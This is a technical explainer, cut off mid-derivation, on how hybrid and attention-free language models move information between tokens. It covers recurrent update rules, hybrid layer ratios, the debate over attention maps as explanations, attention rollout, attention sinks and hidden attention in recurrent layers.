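# Interpreting hybrid and attention-free language models: what carries over from the study of attention

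## How do hybrid and attention-free language models move information between tokens?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since the late 2010s, most large language models have been transformers, which use an operation called attention to let each token draw directly on all the tokens before it. Attention takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts, and many recent models use little or none of it. A hybrid model keeps some attention layers and replaces the rest with recurrent or convolutional layers, which also carry information forward but need far less memory on long texts. An attention-free model, such as Mamba or RWKV, has no attention layers. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrids as the leading design among the strongest models with openly released weights,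 and lists Kimi K3 and the Nemotron, Qwen and MiniMax families.

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by inspecting and altering the numbers inside it. Much of this work was developed on transformers, where attention provides a table of which tokens drew on which others. Recurrent layers produce no such table. Researchers have to find other things to inspect, and the options depend on what these layers compute, so this section explains that computation first.

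### Attention and the KV cache

Inside the model each token position has a vector, 4,096 numbers long in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B. Every layer reads this vector, computes something and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream. Some layers, the feed-forward ones, work on each position separately. The layers or sublayers that move information from one position to another are token mixers, and the choice of token mixer is what separates a hybrid from an ordinary transformer. NVIDIA (2025), in *Nemotron-H*, puts a residual connection around every layer of every type, so its recurrent layers and its attention layers add to one and the same vector. A tool that only reads or edits the residual stream can therefore run on a hybrid as it runs on a transformer. (Kimi K3, a very large hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, departs from this a little: Kimi (2026) replaced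 uniform accumulation across layers with a mechanism that weighs earlier layers' contributions.)

An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. At position $i$ a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query is the vector a position reads with, the key is the vector by which later positions match it, and the value is the content it hands over. The head's output is

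$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The exponential and the division together are the softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The table of all the $\alpha_{ij}$ is the head's attention map.

To produce token 10,001, the head needs the keys and values of the 10,000 tokens before it. The software stores these in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and the model reads all of it to produce each new one. Many models slow the growth by letting several query heads share keys and values. Nemotron-H-8B, for instance, has 32 query heads per attention layer but only 8 key-value heads.

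### The recurrent state

Suppose one drops the exponential and the division and uses the raw match $q_i^\top k_j$ as the weight. Then

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i} v_j\,(k_j^\top q_i)=\Big(\sum_{j\le i}k_jv_j^\top\Big)^{\!\top} q_i .$$

The query is now outside the sum, so the layer can store everything it needs from earlier tokens in a single matrix, with one row per key entry and one column per value entry. Each new token adds one outer product $k_jv_j^\top$ (the table of every key entry times every value entry) to this matrix. As Bandarkar and colleagues recount, Katharopoulos and colleagues made this observation in 2020. The family is called linear attention because the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

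Most of the recurrent layers in current hybrids are refinements of this sum. The simplest adds a decay:

$$S_t=a_tS_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_t^\top q_t .$$

$S_t$ is the recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that the layer updates at every token and reads with the query. The number $a_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state remains. This is the rule of Mamba-2, which computes $a_t$ from the current token, so the layer can keep its memory through one passage and discard it at the next. In Lightning Attention-2, the recurrent mixer in the Ring models, the decay rate does not depend on the input. The Mamba-2 literature writes C, B and x for the query, key and value because the design descends from state space models, which have roots in control theory. Some papers, including *SINKSTATE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also write the state as the transpose of the one here.

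Gated DeltaNet, the mixer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5, changes how the layer writes:

$$S_t=a_t(I-b_tk_tk_t^\top)S_{t-1}+b_tk_tv_t^\top .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $b_t$, again between 0 and 1, is the strength of the write. The formula can be rearranged as $S_t=a_tS_{t-1}+b_tk_t(v_t-a_tS_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$. In this update, called the delta rule, the layer looks up what the decayed state returns for this key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training such models, contrasts this with linear attention, which adds to the state without correcting it.

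To see what the correction does, suppose a story mentions a red door, then mentions it again after somebody has painted it blue, and the layer gives both mentions the same key $k$, of length 1. Let $r$ be the value "red" and $u$ the value "blue", and start from an empty state with $a=b=1$. After the first mention, the state is $kr^\top$ under both rules, and reading with $q=k$ returns $r$ because $k^\top k=1$. At the second mention, the plain sum becomes $kr^\top+ku^\top$, so a read returns $r+u$, which doesn't show which colour came last. The delta rule first multiplies the old state by $I-kk^\top$, which gives $kr^\top-k(k^\top k)r^\top=0$, and then adds $ku^\top$, so a read returns only $u$.

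Decay does not fix the plain sum's problem. With $a=0.9$, the read returns $0.9r+u$, and everything else in memory also shrinks by a tenth. The delta rule leaves other entries unchanged only when their keys are orthogonal to $k$. If the state holds only the old "red" and a value $w$ under another unit key $m$, with $k^\top m=0.3$, then writing "blue" by the delta rule changes what a read with $m$ returns from $w+0.3r$ to $0.91w+0.3u$. The read loses some of $w$ and picks up some of "blue". A softmax head with two identical keys would not do much better on the door itself, since it would give them equal weight and return the average of their values. But its cache still holds $r$ and $u$ as separate entries that another head can tell apart, whereas a recurrent state may no longer contain the earlier value.

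Kimi Delta Attention, the mixer in Moonshot's models, refines the forgetting. Its $a_t$ is a vector with one decay per row of the state:

$$S_t=(I-b_tk_tk_t^\top)\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1}+b_tk_tv_t^\top .$$

If all the entries of $a_t$ are equal, Kimi Delta Attention reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out. A single number $b_t$ still governs the write. The finer control from $a_t$ seems to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points.

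Before the main update, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers run a short convolution over the last few positions (four in Nemotron-H), so the key a position writes under already includes information from the positions just before it. The recurrent state summarises everything so far, in order, and engineers cannot split it by passage. For example, the software in *Glance* (2026), a method for ranking search results with a hybrid model, can copy the full memory after a shared prefix (keys and values for the attention layers, the convolution window and the recurrent state for the others), but it cannot combine the states of separate passages in an arbitrary order.

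### RWKV-7, RecurrentGemma and LFM2

RWKV-7, the 2025 release in an open series of attention-free models, also erases before it writes. In the notation above its rule is

$$S_t=\big(\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)-(b_t\odot e_t)e_t^\top\big)S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The decay and the strength of erasure are both vectors, and the layer erases under one key, $e_t$, while it writes under another, $k_t$. It could clear "red" from one address and file "blue" at a different one.

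RecurrentGemma, which Google released in 2024, has a much simpler memory. Its state is a vector $h_t$, updated by $h_t=a_t\odot h_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\odot(g_t\odot x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the input and $g_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The update has no outer product, so it has no keys for storing information or queries for retrieving it. Each entry of the state is a running average, and the current token adjusts how quickly it changes. The model is a hybrid because it also has attention layers, which partly compensate for the simpler memory by attending over a window of about 2,000 tokens.

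LFM2, from the company Liquid AI, goes further and gives most of its layers no lasting memory whatever. Liquid AI (2025), in the *LFM2 Technical Report*, builds them as gated short convolutions. From the input $h$ a linear map produces three vectors $B$, $C$ and $\tilde h$ at each position, and then

$$y=B\odot\tilde h,\qquad z=\mathrm{Conv}_3(y),\qquad o=\mathrm{Linear}(C\odot z).$$

Here $B$ and $C$ are gates that scale each channel, and are unrelated to the $B$ and $C$ of Mamba-2. The convolution has kernel size 3, so in each channel $z_t$ is a weighted sum of $y_t$, $y_{t-1}$ and $y_{t-2}$. The weights are the same for every text, and only the gates depend on the input. LFM2-1.2B has ten such layers and six attention layers. Each of the ten layers reaches two positions back, so together they can carry information across at most 20 tokens. Anything from further away has to come through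 the attention layers.

Liquid AI arrived at this design through an automated search over many layer types, measuring candidates on real phones and laptops. The search found that once a model had a few attention layers, adding linear attention or state space layers at the same budget did not improve quality. This result holds for small models running on devices, with contexts of up to 32,768 tokens, and may not extend to models a thousand times larger.

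"Liquid" originally referred to liquid time-constant networks, older recurrent networks whose state follows a differential equation and changes faster or slower depending on the input. LFM2, the second generation of "Liquid Foundation Models", has a different architecture. The search for LFM2's design included a descendant of the older networks, called CfC, but the final design does not use it. Findings about how liquid time-constant networks store information in their state do not directly apply to LFM2, because its main layers keep only the last two inputs.

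### How builders combine the layers

In a sequential hybrid, each layer has one token mixer, either recurrent or attention, and the two kinds alternate, for example three recurrent layers and then an attention layer. A parallel hybrid puts both mixers in the same layer, where they read the same input and the layer combines their outputs. Some papers call these arrangements inter-layer and intra-layer. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known parallel family. In a later member, *Falcon-H1R* (2026), each of the 44 layers has 12 attention query heads and 24 state space heads. A parallel hybrid therefore has attention maps in every layer, while a sequential hybrid has them in a minority of layers.

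The table below draws on *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) for the small Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 models, on Bandarkar and colleagues for Granite, OLMo-Hybrid and the larger Qwen3.5, and on *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) for Kimi Linear and Kimi K3. The Nemotron-H and LFM2 figures come from those models' developers.

| Model | Builder | Other token mixer | Attention layers among token-mixing layers | Arrangement |
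|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba (2024) | AI21 Labs | Mamba | 1 in 8 | sequential |
| Nemotron-H-8B (2025) | NVIDIA | Mamba-2 | 4 of 28 | sequential |
| Nemotron-H-56B (2025) | NVIDIA | Mamba-2 | 10 of 64 | sequential |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro (2025) | IBM | Mamba-2 | 4 of 40 | sequential |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B (2025) | TII | Mamba-2 | all 36 | parallel |
| LFM2-1.2B (2025) | Liquid AI | gated short convolution | 6 of 16 | sequential |
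| Kimi Linear 48B (2025) | Moonshot AI | Kimi Delta Attention | 7 of 27 | sequential |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (2026) | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet | 6 of 24 | sequential |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026) | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet | 10 of 40 | sequential |
| OLMo-Hybrid (2026) | Ai2 | Gated DeltaNet variant | 8 of 32 | sequential |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot AI | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93 | sequential |
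| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Moonshot AI | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93, sparse | sequential |

Published attention ratios can't always be compared directly because developers count layers differently. Most count a token mixer and its feed-forward part as one layer, but NVIDIA counts them separately and reports that attention makes up about 8 percent of Nemotron-H's layers (4 of 52). If feed-forward layers are excluded, as in the table, attention makes up one in seven of Nemotron-H's token mixers, a larger share than Granite's one in ten.

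The most recent releases usually have three recurrent layers for every attention layer. *What Broke & Why* presents this ratio as settled by experiment, on the grounds that an even split wastes cache memory and seven to one loses recall. But Granite uses nine to one and Jamba uses seven to one, which suggests that the ratio is less settled. The best order of the layers is also an open question. When Bandarkar and colleagues trained hybrids to imitate a transformer on text in 27 languages, every ordering they tried that began with an attention layer beat the standard one, which begins with recurrent layers. They trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and did not train any model from scratch, so their result casts doubt on the standard order but does not yet establish a better one.

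Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how Kimi K3.1 Pro changes K3's attention. K3's 24 attention layers attend to the full text, while K3.1 Pro uses a small learned indexer to pick up to 2,048 positions for each query and attends only to those. Raschka also describes GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, as a hybrid built on Kimi Delta Attention. NVIDIA has kept Mamba-2 in its Nemotron 3 line, with only a few attention layers according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). In June it extended the line to 550 billion parameters with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

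### Memory, speed and exact recall

Developers accept this complication to save memory and gain speed. In the hybrids that Bandarkar and colleagues trained from the transformer Qwen3-4B, a recurrent layer has 32 heads, each with a 128-by-128 state, so it stores 524,288 numbers however long the text is. An attention layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 entries each for every token, or 2,048 numbers per token. The two layers store the same amount at 256 tokens. The recurrent layer stores more on shorter prompts, while at 32,768 tokens the attention layer's cache is 128 times as large as the recurrent state.

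For whole models, the saving depends on how many attention layers remain. Nemotron-H-8B has 4, while an ordinary transformer that NVIDIA trained on the same data has 32. Both have the same number of key-value heads, so the hybrid's cache grows an eighth as fast. With inputs of 65,536 tokens, NVIDIA measured up to three times the throughput of transformers of similar size. Bandarkar and colleagues, who were not promoting a model, found a similar gain. Their retrieval tests at about 64,000 tokens took 13.5 hours on the hybrid Granite and 61.5 hours on its all-attention counterpart.

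Models with a fixed-size state are weak at exact recall because they have to fit every token's key and value into the same matrix, while a KV cache stores each one separately. The weakness shows most in in-context retrieval, where the model has to answer with a specific item from earlier in the prompt, such as a phone number from a list. A state of $m$ numbers at $p$ bits each can take at most $2^{mp}$ values, so it cannot distinguish more texts than that, and a model with such a state must fail to repeat random text word for word beyond some length. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues proved a gap of this type between recurrent networks and transformers on the task of repeating a long sequence.

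By the counting limit alone, the recurrent layer just described could in principle hold a random text of about 487,000 tokens, at 16 bits per number and with Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. But the leakage in the door example causes problems much earlier. A 128-entry key space has room for only 128 keys at right angles to each other, so entries in a head must interfere once there are more than 128. Trained models do not seem to fill even this space. In three hybrids, Jiang and colleagues found that between 2 and 15 directions out of as many as 128 account for 99 percent of a state's total magnitude, though a direction with little magnitude may still carry a fact that a later question needs.

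In *Zoology* (2023), Arora and colleagues compared how well transformers and attention-free models built on gated convolutions predict ordinary text. They traced 82 percent of the transformers' advantage to cases where the next token repeats an association from earlier in the same text. A transformer with 70 million parameters recalled such associations better than a convolutional model with 1.4 billion.

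Adding more recurrent layers is unlikely to make up for having too few attention layers. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) studied chained lookups, where the answer to one lookup is part of the next question and the model must finish the chain before it outputs a token. A transformer with $L+1$ attention layers can follow a chain of $L$ steps. A hybrid with $L-1$ attention layers cannot, even with $2^{3L^2}$ recurrent linear-attention layers after each of them. However, the proof applies only when the product of head count, head size and bits per number is at most $n^{2^{-4L-2}}$, where $n$ is the prompt length. For $L=2$ and 32 heads of 128 entries at 16 bits, the prompt would need at least $2^{16384}$ tokens. The theorem describes how the two types of layer scale, but it does not predict where a real model will fail.

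Adding a few attention layers to a recurrent model recovers much of the lost recall. The experiments in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) suggest that attention does the lookup while the recurrent layers help to form the query. The extent of the recovery depends on the test. On English retrieval tasks, Bandarkar and colleagues measured 75.2 percent for the hybrid Granite-4.0-H-Micro at 8,000 tokens, against 80.4 percent for its all-attention counterpart. At 64,000 tokens the hybrid led by 61.6 percent to 47.2. In ten other languages it trailed at every length, by 19 points at 8,000 tokens and 3 points at 64,000. The two models also encode position differently, which may explain part of the hybrid's relative improvement on longer texts.

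### Four ways to test a component

Experiments on these models use a few basic tools taken from work on transformers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as the colour of the door, from an activation, meaning any intermediate vector or matrix the network computes. In a removal, researchers set a component's output to zero to see whether the model needs that component. In a transplant, they replace an activation with the one recorded on another prompt and check whether the answer changes accordingly. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to an activation to push the model's output in a chosen direction.

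All four apply directly to the residual stream, but how they apply inside a token mixer depends on the type of mixer. In an attention layer, researchers can transplant the key and value of a single earlier token without changing those of its neighbours. A recurrent state has no separate entry for each token, because each token's contribution merges with everything written before and after it. Researchers can instead swap the whole state, or intervene when a token is written and let the change carry forward through every later update. In a parallel hybrid, researchers who remove a mixer must also specify the branch, since removing "layer 12" would remove both an attention mixer and a recurrent one.

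## What does an attention map show when most layers have none?

People often treat a large weight in an attention map as evidence that the word at that position influenced the output. This assumes that the vector at that position still mostly represents the word there, and that the model would have answered differently if the attention head had attended to other positions. Researchers have argued about the second assumption since 2019. In a hybrid model, the first also needs checking, because recurrent layers have usually moved information between positions before the vectors reach an attention head.

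### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main models first processed the words with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and then used one attention layer to take a weighted average of its hidden states. Most of today's hybrids also begin with recurrence and put attention above it, so these old results are more relevant to them than one might expect.

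In one test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. For a negative film review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also constructed an attention map for the same review that put its weight on quite different words but produced the same prediction. They argued that if two incompatible maps produce the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

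Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a model's attention weights cannot vary freely, because the model computes them with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a map could be one valid explanation among several. Some of the datasets could not settle the question. Forcing all weights to be equal lowered the score on a news-topic task only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that classifier hardly needed attention. The drop was larger on a task of recognising diabetes from hospital notes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

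Wiegreffe and Pinter then handed the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. With weights from a model that they had trained to predict the same things while attending differently, it scored 0.503. The learned weights therefore contained real information about which words mattered. (On a similar task about anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.)

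Jain and Wallace had run another test, which Wiegreffe and Pinter found convincing. It calculated the rank correlation between attention weights and other measures of a word's importance, including how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word. A correlation of 1 means the same ordering, and 0 means no relation. On film reviews the average correlation was 0.37 with the LSTM, but about 0.65 when a simple encoder processed each word separately before attention. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, it was about 0.1 with the LSTM and again 0.65 without it. Both encoders classified about equally well. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the low correlations, since each of its hidden states can contain information from every word, while the map labels each state with a single word. They cautioned that the other importance measures are not ground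 truth either. Still, the attention layer was the same in both cases, and its map was a far better guide to the words when no earlier layer had mixed information between them.

The general dispute was still open in 2024. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes both positions as based mainly on experiments, and cites researchers who argue that the answer depends heavily on the task. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken, and that the effective part of the weights, once isolated, has a causal role in predictions.

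Researchers widely agree that a raw attention weight doesn't reflect the size of the vector it multiplies, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A weight of 0.85 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.085, while a weight of 0.05 on a value vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.2. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. The correction also works in a hybrid's attention layers, because it uses only quantities from within the layer. But it still measures only how much each position contributes, and doesn't identify which tokens supplied the content at that position.

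### Multiplying maps across layers

Positions mix in a transformer as well. By the sixth layer, the vector at position 3 contains material that earlier attention layers brought in from elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace this material back to the input tokens. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the map of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and $I$ the identity matrix. Rollout computes

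$$R^{(l)}=\big(\tfrac12A^{(l)}+\tfrac12I\big)\,R^{(l-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I .$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $R^{(l)}$ estimates the share of the vector at position $i$ that came from token $j$. The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward, and the method assumes that this connection accounts for half. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the same calculation as multiplying the weights along each path from the token to the position, then adding up the results for all paths.

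Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking it out and recording the change in the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention weights had a correlation of 0.29 with this measure, and rollout had 0.71. On a larger model trained to classify sentiment, the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13, this time against a measure based on gradients. Their main test favoured rollout because the model was small and one word usually decides the answer. Ferrando and colleagues report that later researchers criticised rollout for its simplistic assumptions.

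Both of these models let every position attend to the whole text, including later words. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the first tokens in a language model where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. For example, suppose each of three positions attends equally to itself and all earlier positions in two successive layers, and ignore the residual connection. After the second layer, rollout attributes 0.61 of the third position to token 1, 0.28 to token 2 and 0.11 to token 3. Token 1 has the largest share because every position can attend to it at every layer, not because any head gave it extra weight. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for this before applying rollout to such models.

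Rollout multiplies one table for each layer that moves information between positions. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 such layers, but only six have attention maps, so 18 factors in the product are missing. Multiplying only the six available maps is equivalent to using the identity matrix for the other 18 layers, which assumes that these recurrent layers moved no information between positions. Researchers can compute a substitute table, called hidden attention, from a recurrent layer's update rule. Parallel hybrids such as Falcon-H1 have attention maps in every layer, but those maps omit the information moved by the recurrent branch in the same layer.

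A small example shows how misleading the assumption can be. Take a prompt of four tokens. In an attention layer, the final position reads positions 1 to 4 with weights 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.05, and anyone looking at this map would conclude that the model is using token 3. Beneath it, however, a recurrent layer had built position 1 from token 1 alone and position 2 from tokens 1 and 2 equally. It had built position 3 from tokens 1, 2 and 3 in shares of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and position 4 from all four tokens equally. Multiplying the attention weights by the recurrent layer's table gives

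$$\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.05&0.85&0.05\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0&0\\0.7&0.1&0.2&0\\0.25&0.25&0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}0.6825&0.1225&0.1825&0.0125\end{pmatrix}.$$

Token 1 supplies about 0.68 of what the head collects, and token 3 about 0.18. Most of token 1's share, 0.595, arrives through position 3, because the head reads that position and it mostly holds information from token 1.

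The example leaves out the residual connection. If the recurrent layer's output makes up only half of each vector and the position's own token supplies the other half, as rollout assumes, then token 3's share rises to 0.52 and token 1's falls to 0.37. In this example, token 1's share stays larger than token 3's only while the residual connection supplies less than about 38 percent of each vector. Whether a map in a real hybrid points to the right token therefore depends on how much the model's recurrent layers add to the residual stream, which the map doesn't show.

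The example also assumes that all shares are positive. In a recurrent layer, shares can be negative because the delta rule subtracts old content before it writes. Two tokens could then contribute 1.5 and -0.5, which still add up to 1. Multiplying tables with negative entries is still valid, but the results can no longer be read as the fraction of the vector that came from each token.

### How far convolutions and recurrent layers carry information

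A convolution of width $w$ reaches only $w-1$ positions back, so an attention-style map of it would have non-zero entries only on the diagonal and in a narrow band beside it. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, LFM2-2.6B has eight attention layers and 22 convolutions of width 3. Together, the convolutions can carry information across at most 44 positions. Liquid AI interleaves the two kinds of layer, so the reach between neighbouring attention layers is shorter. Spreading the convolutions as evenly as possible before, between and after the attention layers would put two or three in each stretch, giving a reach of four or six positions.

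This makes the first attention layer of such a model fairly easy to interpret. A large weight on position 500 refers to a short span of text ending there, so a researcher could highlight the span instead of the single word. Later attention layers are harder to interpret, because an earlier one may have brought in content from anywhere in the prompt, and a convolution may then have passed it on to the next position. Even a shift of one position can matter, since neighbouring positions may attend to completely different parts of the text.

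Liquid AI credits LFM2's attention layers with long-range retrieval. Its design search supports this only indirectly, because it showed that a few attention layers are enough for good scores but did not trace what any of those layers attends to.

A recurrent state has no fixed limit on how far back it reaches, but its entries fade as more tokens arrive. With a decay of 0.9 per token, less than 0.003 percent of an entry remains after 100 tokens, while with a decay of 0.999, 37 percent remains after 1,000. Where the decay is fixed, as in Lightning Attention-2, one could calculate the effective range once for each head. In Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet the range changes with the text, and even the first attention layer may read a position whose vector contains information from thousands of tokens earlier.

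### Attention sinks and massive activations

Some large attention weights have little to do with the content of the prompt. In most transformers, many heads place much of their attention on one uninformative token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first in the text. The residual stream at that token tends to contain massive activations, a handful of entries that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. In ordinary transformers, these entries stay large through most of the middle layers.

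Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined how this changes when most layers are recurrent. They used a public collection of 24-layer models that varied in the kind of recurrent layer (five kinds), size (340 million or 1.3 billion parameters) and number of attention layers. For each of 500 inputs from encyclopaedia text, scientific papers, mathematics, code and multilingual text, they picked the token that received the most attention and tracked its largest activation from layer to layer.

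In hybrids with two attention layers, the activation rose sharply just before each attention layer and fell afterwards. Within each run of recurrent layers, the largest value was in the last layer before attention in at least 99.4 percent of cases, whichever type of recurrent layer the model used. Activations at ordinary tokens often peaked in the same place, but much less sharply. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model, the peak at the sink was on average about eight times the highest value earlier in the run, compared with 1.2 times for ordinary tokens.

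With more attention layers, the activation stays high between the peaks and begins to resemble the ordinary transformer pattern. The table gives the average activation in the recurrent layers between two peaks, as a percentage of the smaller peak, for the 1.3-billion-parameter models that Su and colleagues measured. They use the label "3:1" in the last column to mean that one layer in three is an attention layer. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, so one layer in four is an attention layer.

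| Recurrent layer | 2 attention layers of 24 | 4 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 18.8 | 60.0 | 85.4 |
| HGRN | 7.2 | 40.2 | 92.5 |
| Gated linear attention | 27.3 | 51.7 | 88.0 |
| DeltaNet | 23.1 | 44.6 | 84.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.4 | 26.6 | 77.8 |

The attention layers appear to cause the pattern. When Su and colleagues trained small hybrids with a single attention layer placed early, in the middle or late, the peak moved with that layer. They also found peaks before attention layers in 12 public models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with up to 397 billion parameters. The peaks varied much more in size than in location. Adding an output gate, which scales what attention adds to the residual stream, shrank the peaks considerably but did not remove them.

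In one Gated DeltaNet model, Su and colleagues tracked a single entry of the sink token's vector across layers. Layer 11 wrote a very large value to that entry. In layer 12, an attention layer, later positions attended disproportionately to this token, and the layer then added a value of opposite sign that cancelled most of the first. The recurrent layers thus seem to prepare a sink shortly before an attention layer uses it, whereas a transformer maintains one throughout.

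The model depends on these values. In six Gated DeltaNet hybrids, Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest entries to zero at the input of every attention layer. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. Accuracy fell from 36.9 to 4.3 percent on the hardest of three tests of finding a planted item in a long text, but only from 70.1 to 66.8 percent on questions about everyday physics. In the two models where they also tried zeroing four random entries instead, accuracy stayed near normal.

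Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the first token cannot contain anything about the text after it. The facts needed for the retrieval tests were never stored there, yet deleting a few numbers at that position stopped the models from retrieving them. One explanation is that softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend to something. Earlier work that Su and colleagues cite connects outliers of this kind to heads that learn to do nothing. Without a sink, those heads might spread their attention over ordinary tokens and add noise to the residual stream.

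In a hybrid's attention maps, then, a large weight on the first token usually reflects how the head operates and doesn't help explain the answer. Other sinks are harder to recognise. Su and colleagues also found them at full stops, commas, line breaks and words such as "the". A recurrent layer in a hybrid could have stored a summary of a sentence at its full stop, and a head reading that summary would produce the same bright column in the map as a head using the full stop as a sink. Comparing the lengths of the value vectors may help to tell them apart. Replacing the full stop's vector with one from a different sentence would be a stronger test, because it should change the answer only if the head was reading a summary.

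### A map from a single sentence

Published interpretations of hybrid maps sometimes rest on very little evidence. In *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models*, Babarytskyi and Babarytskyi (2026) trained an 11-million-parameter hybrid on simple children's stories. It has two recurrent "Dynamic Wave" layers, which they designed, followed by two attention layers. They ran the sentence "Tom found a big tree and decided to climb it" through the model and plotted the first attention layer's map. The largest weight from the position of "it" was 0.25, on the position of "tree", and the weight from "climb" to that same position was 0.44. The largest weight from the full stop was 0.29, on "Tom". They consider this consistent with a division of labour in which the recurrent layers keep a running summary and attention retrieves specific earlier words.

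They acknowledge that the observation comes from one example sentence and call the analysis illustrative. Another reason for caution is that three quarters of the attention from "it" went to positions other than "tree". The map also sits above two recurrent layers, so the vector at "tree" already carried information from earlier words. In the paper's measurements, the average forgetting rate in the first recurrent layer was between 0.53 and 1.49 for every word before the full stop. The layer multiplies its old state by $e^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is this rate, so a channel with an average rate would still hold between 23 and 59 percent of its state from "big" when it reached "tree". Not much of "Tom", four words back, would survive in such a channel, but individual channels may forget more slowly than the average. The second recurrent layer then mixes the positions again.

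The head may well have linked "it" to the tree. One could test this by replacing "tree" with "rock" and checking whether the continuation changes. One could also repeat the plot on a few hundred sentences with known referents, and compare the result with the maps of the all-attention model trained on the same stories.

### What a map establishes

An attention map shows the exact weights by which a head multiplied the value vector at each position. If a head gives position 40 a weight of 0.9, only 0.1 is left for all the other positions, whatever the recurrent layers had put at position 40. The weight alone does not determine the size of the contribution, since a small weight on a long value vector can add more than a large weight on a short one. Even if a token's own position received a small weight, its information may have reached the head through another position, as with token 1 in the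 worked example.

Researchers need a probe or a transplant to find out what the vector at position 40 contained. They need an intervention to find out whether reading it affected the answer, since a head's map can change while the answer stays the same. These experiments take much less work with the map, which narrows down where to look. Qwen3.5-0.8B has only six attention layers, so researchers can check the maps of all its heads and list the few whose attention moves to the right position when the question changes.

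## Can a recurrent layer be given an attention map of its own?

A recurrent layer has no attention map, but one can derive a substitute, called hidden attention or, in some papers, implicit attention, from the layer's update rule. To compute it, one follows a token's value from when the layer writes it into the state to when a later position reads it, and multiplies together the factors the layer applies along the way. The result describes exactly what the recurrence computes, but its numbers don't mean the same thing as those in an ordinary attention map.

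### Unrolling the recurrence

Take the rule of Mamba-2, $S_t=a_tS_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$, and start from an empty state. The first three states are

$$S_1=k_1v_1^\top,\qquad S_2=a_2k_1v_1^\top+k_2v_2^\top,\qquad S_3=a_3a_2k_1v_1^\top+a_3k_2v_2^\top+k_3v_3^\top .$$

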